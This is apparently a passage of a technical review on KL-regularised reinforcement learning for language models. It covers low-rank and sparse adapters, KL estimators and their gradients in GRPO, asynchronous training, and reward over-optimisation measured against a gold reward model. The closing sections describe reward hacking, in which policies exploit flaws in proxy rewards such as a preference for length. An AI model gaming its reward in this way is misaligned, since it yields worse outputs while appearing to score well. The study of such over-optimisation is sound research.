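In the example with β = 0.1, π* gives (1,1) a probability of 91%, (0,0) a probability of 9% and mixed pairs almost nothing. No single value of p can produce this distribution. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π*). The KL term is an average over the trained policy's own outputs, so it heavily penalises producing pairs that π* almost never produces. The objective is therefore highest at p ≈ 0.9999, where the policy produces almost no mixed pairs but also almost never produces (0,0).

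Maximum-likelihood training on samples from π* instead minimises the forward divergence, KL(π*‖π). The solution matches the overall frequency of option 1, so p ≈ 0.91. This policy produces worthless mixed pairs 17% of the time, so its average reward is only 0.83.

A third method fits the log-probabilities of π* by least squares. Zhang uses this approach in KLPO, and notes that its minimiser can differ from that of the penalised objective when the policy class is restricted. If the samples come from the reference policy, only 9% are (1,1), the best pair, so errors on that pair get little weight. With the exact normalising constant, the best fit is p ≈ 0.007, close to the worse optimum. All three methods would return π* if the class contained it. DPO and penalised RL can likewise produce different policies within a restricted class, even with unlimited preference data.

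### Low-rank adapters

The most common way to narrow the class in practice is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank at most r. The constant α sets the update's scale. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, r = 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

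The best-known evidence that this is enough for RL is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines. The company trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on grade-school and competition mathematics. A rank-1 adapter with about 3 million parameters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. The company tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harder problems, the learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical.

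Thinking Machines had expected this after comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the size of the adapter. If the reward for each response carries about one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provide about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter. The adapter therefore has room to store the information from the rewards, but the class of policies it can represent may still not contain a good one, as the earlier model with a single "yes" probability illustrates.

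Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA does. Their method, TinyLoRA, turns a short trainable vector into an update for each frozen weight matrix, using the matrix's main directions and fixed random matrices. Many weight matrices can share the same vector, so the total can be as low as one trainable parameter. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

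| Trained parameters | Instruct model | Math model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

On the instruct model, 196 parameters gave 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while even 100,000 parameters gave only 80% on the math model. The scores for full fine-tuning come from another group's paper, so differences in training may account for part of either shortfall.

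On grade-school problems, training just 13 parameters with RL raised the instruct model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training fits the model to every detail of the solutions, whereas a reward indicates which details matter. They also found that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models, and mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A very small policy class around a pretrained model can contain a good policy if the model already has most of the skill.

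LoRA did less well in other tests. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 44.9% with full fine-tuning, and to 42.5% with LoRA at rank 32. With LoRA at rank 1, it stayed at 40.5%. DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%. At 7 billion parameters, LoRA and DoRA scored almost the same, 54.8% and 55.0%.

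The results of Yin and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that RL needs a minimum of expressive power. They used the same learning rate for all methods, and the only other rates they tried were lower. If LoRA needs a rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, its runs may have learned too slowly. They also attribute to a lack of capacity the result of a method that only rescales activations, whose score fell from 40.5% before training to 22.3%. But the policies this method can represent include the untrained model, so the best of them can't score below 40.5%, and the drop must come from training.

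In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,399 hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3% with a rank-1 adapter of 2.7 million parameters, 73.1% at rank 64, and 4.7% at rank 128 with 348 million parameters. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3%. Every rank-1 update is also a possible rank-128 update, so the best rank-128 policy must be at least as good as the best rank-1 policy.

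Doubling the batch size made the problem worse, cutting the rank-64 result to 8.7%. A second random seed gave nearly the same figures. Doubling the batch size also halved the number of training steps, but the rank-8 adapter still reached 64.0% under the same conditions. Kazakov and Javat used one recipe for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank might move the point of collapse. Thinking Machines, which did tune the learning rates, saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. DoRA and another structured adapter scored 84.0% in the first run, but over three seeds they averaged 74% to 75% with standard deviations of about 10 points, so they were not clearly better than full fine-tuning, which scored 73%.

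Two smaller comparisons of low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning gave different results. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on failed attempts, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difference of about half a question out of 30. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used language models to grade responses against rubrics. Full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 under three versions of the reward, while rank-32 LoRA scored 0.295 under all three. The paper suggests that the adapter's capacity was the limit. But the compute budget was fixed and LoRA's responses were two to four times shorter, so the adapter may instead have changed less within that budget.

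### Random subsets of the weights

Developers can also narrow the class by training only a random subset of the original weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) did this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. They trained a random 1% of the weights, about 4.9 million in the smaller model and 15 million in the larger, and froze the rest. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets they tried matched or beat full fine-tuning, although any two shared almost no weights. Performance held up fairly well down to 0.05% of the weights but dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger.

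The sparse runs needed learning rates 100 to 10,000 times the rate for full fine-tuning, and they collapsed more often. Some of the drop in performance at extreme sparsity may therefore come from difficulty with optimisation.

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by arguing that small policy updates lie in a low-dimensional space, which almost any random subset of weights can cover. They estimate about 44 dimensions for the smaller model, but the estimate comes from 150 saved gradients, so it could not have exceeded 150. It also doesn't explain why training fails with tens of thousands of parameters if 44 dimensions are enough. TinyLoRA succeeds with a few hundred parameters, though on larger models, which suggests that the directions in which the parameters can move the policy matter as well as the number of parameters.

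### Do few parameters keep the policy close?

A policy from a small class can still have a large KL divergence from the reference. The shared-probability policy has one parameter but can move 2.41 nats, and it could move much further from a reference that rarely picked option 1. The class can also exclude policies very close to the reference. Starting from p = 0.3, raising the chance of a second 1 to 0.4 only when the first choice was 1 gives a KL divergence of just 0.007 nats, but no single value of p produces that policy.

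In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics for 300 steps, using LoRA adapters of rank 4 to 128. KL from the reference grew with rank and was roughly ten times higher at rank 64 and above than at rank 16 and below. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, a rank-16 adapter kept the model about ten times closer to the reference than full fine-tuning did. A KL penalty of β = 0.05 made much less difference than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the reward collapsed to zero under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA.

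Rottman and colleagues interpret this as implicit regularisation, and support it with an upper bound on a one-layer model's KL. The bound rises with rank, but also with the learning rate and the number of steps, so it doesn't cap how far a long run can drift. Their experiments used a single random seed and a single learning rate, which again may be too low for LoRA. On the Gemma model without a penalty, accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, so the adapters that stayed closest to the reference also learned least. A fairer test would compare the KL of LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal reward, with each at its own best learning rate.

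## Do real implementations optimise the penalised objective?

The theory assumes that training follows the gradient of E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), but a lot of software follows a different gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points to likely cases in open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. The mistake is easy to make because a formula can estimate the KL divergence correctly on average and still have the wrong gradient.

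### Estimating KL from samples

A trainer can't sum over every possible response, so it has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. It can still sum over the vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* bases its estimator on this idea. Most software uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy sampled, which takes less computation.

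Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three ways to do this. Let u = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled token y. Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Its average is correct, but individual values are often negative, although the KL divergence never is. To get k3, Schulman adds u − 1, where u = π_ref(y)/π(y). This term averages zero over tokens sampled from π because Σ π(y) π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so the estimator's average stays correct. k3 is never negative because log u is never more than u − 1.

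In the two-answer example from the start, the reference gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, and training has brought the policy to an even split. Treating each answer as a single token, the estimators give:

| Sampled token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.68 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| B | 3.91 | 7.65 | 2.93 |
| Average | 1.61 | 3.94 | 1.61 |

The true KL divergence is 1.61 nats, so k1 and k3 are both right on average, and k3 varies less from sample to sample. k2's average is far too high here, though it is accurate when the two policies are close. Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. k2 was off by only 0.2% on average. With a true KL of 0.5, k2 was off by 25% on average, and k3's advantage over k1 was much smaller.

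All of this assumes that the tokens come from the policy whose KL is being estimated. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that if they come from any other source, the average of k3 is still a non-negative measure of difference but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence more than its value. Let k be any of the estimators. Changing the parameters changes both the value of k on each sample and the chance of drawing that sample, so by the product rule

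∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π]

Developers can add βk to the *loss*, which the optimiser minimises, or subtract it from the *reward*, and each choice gives only one of these terms. If they add it to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and gives the first term. If they subtract it from the reward, the program treats k as a constant and the policy gradient gives the second term.

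For k1, the reference does not depend on the parameters, so ∇k1 = ∇log π. The average of this over the policy's own samples is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Placing k1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. The second term must then be the whole gradient, so it is correct to place k1 in the reward, as PPO-based RLHF traditionally does.

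For k3, the gradient is ∇k3 = (1 − u)∇log π. The 1 averages to zero as before, and the rest gives

−Σ π(y) [π_ref(y)/π(y)] ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so at each token it follows the gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. (Tang and Munos swap these two names.) Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the u − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the expected gradient by the same constant.

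The next table applies each placement to a single token with two possible values. It shows how strongly the penalty pulls B's log-odds back toward the reference, per unit of β. A negative number means the penalty pushes them further away.

| Placement | B moved from 1% to 50% | B moved from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward (correct) | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in reward | 0.66 | −0.20 |
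| k3 in loss | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The negative entry arises because k3 is positive whether a token has become more or less likely. When B has fallen from 50% to 10%, k3 gives a penalty of 2.39 for sampling B and only 0.14 for sampling A, so training makes B even rarer. The correct penalty, k1, gives a bonus of 1.61 for B and a penalty of 0.59 for A.

Although k2 is biased, it has the right gradient in the loss, since ∇k2 = log(π/π_ref) ∇log π. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for another reason. Its method compares whole responses, whose log-ratios can be large, and k3 contains the exponential of the log-ratio. If the reference makes a response 20 nats more likely than the policy does, k3 is about 485 million, while k2 is 200. k2 was the most stable of the three in the paper's test on Sudoku puzzles.

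### The target of k3 in the loss

A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum from the Gibbs policy. Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a reference that is correct with probability p₀, the optimal success rate p satisfies p(1 − p) = β(p − p₀).

At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy answers the 1% question correctly 99.6% of the time and the one-in-a-million question 2.2% of the time. The forward-KL optimum answers both correctly about 90% of the time. Forward KL penalises the policy for making the reference's usual answers less likely, but reducing a near-certain wrong answer to 10% adds only about log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the divergence, however rare the right answer was. At β = 0.1 the resulting penalty is 0.23, well below the reward gain of 0.9.

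The calculation treats the whole answer as one token, but it still means that a limit derived from the Gibbs formula may not apply to a run that uses GRPO's penalty. In a finite run, the difference may not matter for the rarest answers, since training may never sample them.

Tang and Munos tested the difference in targets on a problem with 100 possible answers. Training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the Gibbs policy, and the error relative to the Gibbs policy levelled off even with more samples per step. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward for the same KL as the correct token-level gradient. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal.

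The choice mattered much more when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

### Tokens and whole responses

A penalty at each token can have the right gradient for that token and the wrong one for the response. An early token affects which later tokens the policy writes, and so how much KL it accumulates afterwards. The full gradient is

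E_π[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t) Σ_{j≥t} log( π(y_j|s_j)/π_ref(y_j|s_j) ) ]

so each token is responsible for its own log-ratio and all the later ones. A token-level loss keeps only the term with j = t.

Suppose one early token switches the response into a style in which the policy has drifted by 0.05 nats per token, and a thousand tokens follow. The switch leads to 50 nats of divergence, but a token-level loss penalises that token only for its own log-ratio. Putting k1 in the reward avoids this problem if the algorithm credits each token with later penalties, as it would with any other reward.

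The mismatch is worse with k3 in the loss. Each token's forward KL is computed after a prefix written by the current policy, whereas the forward KL of a whole response averages over text from the reference. Summing the token-level gradients therefore doesn't give the gradient of either the forward or the reverse KL between whole responses. In the imitation experiment, the full gradient reduced KL faster than the best token-level method, and two standard ways of reducing its noise sped it up further.

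### Testing the four placements

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled each batch from the current policy. They tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems (in domain) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions (out of domain).

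| Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| k3 in reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | token-level forward KL | stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether it was stable at 0.1. Where training was stable, the models performed about as well as those trained with no penalty, as expected from the zero average gradient. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability. The collapse with k3 in the reward is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which this placement pushed a token further from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

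Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss on every task. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain on Qwen was 6.21% in domain and 19.06% out of domain. A relative gain of 19% would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. On Llama, the gain was larger in domain (15.94%) than out of domain (3.65%). The results therefore do not support a general rule that a correct gradient helps most on out-of-domain tasks.

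The experiments also do not show why one placement did better. The two placements impose different penalties, so the same β can constrain the policy more under one than under the other. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy in these experiments, so the placement that constrained the policy less would have an advantage regardless of bias. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, but said this did not directly explain the difference in performance. Comparing the two placements at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did, would be a fairer test.

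In another test, Shah and colleagues placed the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. They trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. All three configurations with a correct gradient (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) beat k3 in the loss. Of these, k1 in the reward did best in domain and k3 in both places did best out of domain. The advantage is therefore less likely to be an accident of one estimator. But the three configurations share a target and a penalty strength, so the test doesn't separate the effect of bias from that of a looser limit.

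A correct penalty can also do worse than no penalty. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, and the run without a penalty did better than those with β = 0.1.

### Correcting GRPO's penalty

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify a further problem with GRPO's penalty. After the first gradient step on a batch, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. GRPO corrects for this in the reward part of its objective but not in the KL part. Zhang and colleagues correct the KL part by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio w = π/π_old.

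This also fixes the gradient when the data are fresh. Although w then equals 1, its gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the missing second term:

∇(w k3) = w [ k3 + (1 − u) ] ∇log π = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

In the table of pulls, this amounts to adding the two k3 rows, which gives the correct values of 1.15 and 0.20. The correction also removes a source of very large gradients. For example, if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.0001, u is 1,000. The uncorrected gradient then multiplies ∇log π by −999, while the corrected one multiplies it by −6.9w, and w is small if the older policy gave the token a much higher probability than the current policy does.

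*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopts this correction and identifies tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference as the worst case for the old formula. It reports that the change makes convergence more stable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an alternative that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. That gradient is unbiased for each token when the data are fresh, but not when they are stale.

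Zhang and colleagues report that their method scores up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference policy, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone. The correction also applies only to individual tokens. Correcting whole responses for stale data requires multiplying all the token ratios together, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product is very noisy for long responses.

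### When the sampler and trainer differ

Large training runs increasingly use *asynchronous* training, in which some machines (the *sampler*) generate responses while others (the *trainer*) update the model. An agent may take minutes to finish a task, so making every machine wait for the slowest one would waste much of the hardware. The sampler therefore keeps generating with the last checkpoint it received, which may be many updates old by the time the trainer uses the responses.

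The sampler and the trainer can compute different probabilities even when they hold the same weights. Zhang attributes this to sampling settings, quantisation (storing numbers at lower precision) and different numerical kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. The differences for each token are small, but they accumulate. If each token's log-probability is off by a random 0.01 or so, the total over 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 1 nat, which makes the probability ratio for the whole response wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The DeepSeek developers correct for part of this by using the sampling software's own probabilities for π_old. They also drop below-average responses when the trainer has moved too far from the sampler.

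Using k1 as a loss term is harmful when the trainer's policy π differs from the sampler's policy π_old. The term's average gradient is zero over fresh samples from π, but it is −∇KL(π_old‖π) over samples from π_old. Minimising the term therefore pushes the trainer away from the sampler, which makes the samples even more off-policy.

Shah and colleagues tested all four placements with asynchronous training. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a given set of numbers, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward, and with no KL penalty. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, although neither gives an exact gradient on stale data. The pattern was the same when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at an asynchrony level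 of 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

A likely reason is that the penalty keeps both the sampler and the trainer near the same fixed model, and so near each other. If so, limiting the distance between them directly with a tighter trust region might also stabilise training. These experiments can't show whether it would, because they compared the penalty only with no penalty.

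### Anchoring the penalty at the sampler

KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), which Zhang proposed in September 2026 and revised in October, builds the mismatch into the objective. It penalises divergence from the sampler, μ, instead of from a fixed reference. For whole responses, taking the log of the Gibbs formula gives

β log( π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − c(x)

where c(x) is β times the log of the normalising constant. KLPO treats this as a regression problem. It adjusts the trainer so that β times the log-ratio matches the reward minus c(x) as closely as possible, in squared error, on the sampler's own responses.

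The gradient of KLPO's squared error contains no importance ratio to clip. If a response has become 20 times as likely under the trainer as under the sampler, an importance-weighted update multiplies its gradient by 20. KLPO instead adds β log 20, or about 3β, to the error whose square it minimises. The sampler's recorded probabilities must still be accurate, because any mistake in them shifts the log-ratio.

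The term c(x) is hard to compute because it depends on the rewards of all possible responses. With several responses to a prompt, a trainer can fit c(x) as the intercept of the regression. With only one, the intercept absorbs the whole error and leaves no training signal. Zhang instead regresses at each token on the advantage, whose average under the sampler is zero. The best intercept is then β KL(μ‖π) for the next token, which the trainer can compute from the next-token distributions of μ and π.

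Advantages usually require a critic, but Zhang proves that the final reward can replace them without changing the expected gradient. The resulting update direction is

Σ_t ( r − β ℓ_t ) [ ∇log π(y_t|s_t) − Σ_v μ(v|s_t) ∇log π(v|s_t) ]

where ℓ_t is the log of the trainer's probability for the sampled token divided by the sampler's. The first factor shrinks as a rewarded token becomes more likely, so the update weakens as it approaches its target. The second subtracts the average gradient over the tokens the sampler might have chosen. Without this subtraction, a constant added to every reward would make the trainer imitate or avoid whatever the sampler wrote. The method needs only one response per prompt, and the result holds even when tools return random outputs.

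The exact version requires the sampler's full next-token distribution at every position, which takes a lot of storage. Drawing a few extra tokens at each position takes less and keeps the gradient correct on average, but adds noise. Storing only the most likely tokens also takes less, but generally changes the gradient.

KLPO acts as a trust region, so it does not correct the penalty toward a fixed reference. When a batch mixes responses from several checkpoints, each checkpoint defines a different target, and the result is a compromise that depends on how stale the data are. The main text reports no experiments, and Zhang lists large-scale evaluation as a next step, so there is no evidence yet on whether KLPO trains more reliably than importance weighting with a corrected penalty.

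## How far does limiting KL prevent reward over-optimisation?

A training run can optimise the penalised objective correctly and still produce a worse model, because the reward in that objective is only a proxy for the true reward. In *over-optimisation*, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Limiting KL is the standard defence, since it keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first extensive measurements of how the true reward changes as KL grows.

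### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring the true reward throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed *gold reward* model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both scores.

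They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, with β = 0 in all but one set of runs. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
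|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored a tornado far above a sponge. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores for riddles are not always right. On a single prompt the gold score varies erratically, but averaged over many prompts it rises smoothly to a peak and then falls. The experiment measures the gap between the two reward models. Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation that it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

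### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n trains nothing, but its choices define a policy, and that policy has a KL divergence from the reference. Let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Best-of-n therefore multiplies a response's probability by n u^(n−1). The average log of this factor, over the responses that best-of-n picks, is

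KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n.

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 in best-of-n sampling adds only about 4 nats to the reverse KL. The forward KL is far larger, because best-of-n almost never returns a response whose reward is mediocre for the reference policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the forward KL by n − 1 − log n, which is 992 nats at n = 1,000.

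The reverse-KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. If the reference has just two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long texts, which rarely repeat.

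### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows a different curve for each method. With their coefficients renamed a and b, to keep β for the penalty weight, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

RL: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, and d is √KL. The coefficients depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

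best-of-n: d = a/(2b), with R = a²/(4b)

RL: d = exp(a/b − 1), with R = b exp(a/b − 1)

(A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the peak's position, not its height.) The formulas also give the cost of missing the peak, which is the same for any positive a and b:

| KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | RL: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
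| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses much less true reward than going to four times the best KL, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is should err on the low side. For RL, the peak is also hard to guess because it occurs at a KL of exp(2(a/b − 1)), so raising a/b from 2.5 to 3 moves it from 20 nats to 55.

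Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then passed a strict test by predicting the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The RL curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong near that point, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

They also suggest what the coefficients mean. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the proxy gain that is real is

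Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is real, so the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward. Noise of this type lowers a but can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence b, mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

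Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

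### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL to measure how much optimisation a method has done. This makes sense for some kinds of search. If a method samples from the reference until a response falls in a chosen set, the KL is the negative log of the set's probability under the reference, so it depends only on how selective the search was.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to over-optimise. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They point out that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. If a response contains 100 places where two phrasings are equally good and equally likely, a policy that always picks the first phrasing has moved 69 nats from the reference with no change in reward. Picking the best of 1,000 responses,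 by comparison, takes less than 6 nats. Harmful changes can also take little KL. If the reference already uses a trick 1% of the time, a policy can use it every time with a KL of at most 4.6 nats.

A KL budget that is safe for one algorithm may therefore be too loose or too tight for another. RL and best-of-n looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. RL still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

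### The penalty as early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold reward was about the same for every weight, including zero. A stronger penalty only made KL, and with it the gold reward, level off sooner. They conclude that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early.

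The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given KL. This fits the theory, since the Gibbs policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL. But the gold reward at a given KL did not rise, so the gap between the two widened. This can't be true of every proxy, because if the proxy agreed perfectly with the gold model, any extra proxy reward would also be extra gold reward. The penalised runs also take more steps to reach a given KL, and the policy may exploit the proxy further during those extra steps.

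Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and say they have seen some evidence of this. PPO's trust region was also active in every run, so the experiment compares a trust region plus a penalty with a trust region alone. They note that the trust region slows the growth of KL from the starting policy, but say they don't know why this appears to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

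Even if the KL penalty only acts as early stopping, it can be convenient, because a strong enough penalty holds the policy at a certain KL however long the run lasts. Someone still has to choose that KL, and they can't do so by looking for a peak in the proxy reward, because it is still rising when the gold reward peaks.

Later results partly conflict with these findings. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of responses it preferred to a reference answer.

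| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The penalty did better than early stopping at every size, whereas the second and third rows should be about equal if a penalty were only a form of early stopping. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty weight at each size and the unpenalised runs had no such setting. The table also compares the chosen checkpoints, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL.

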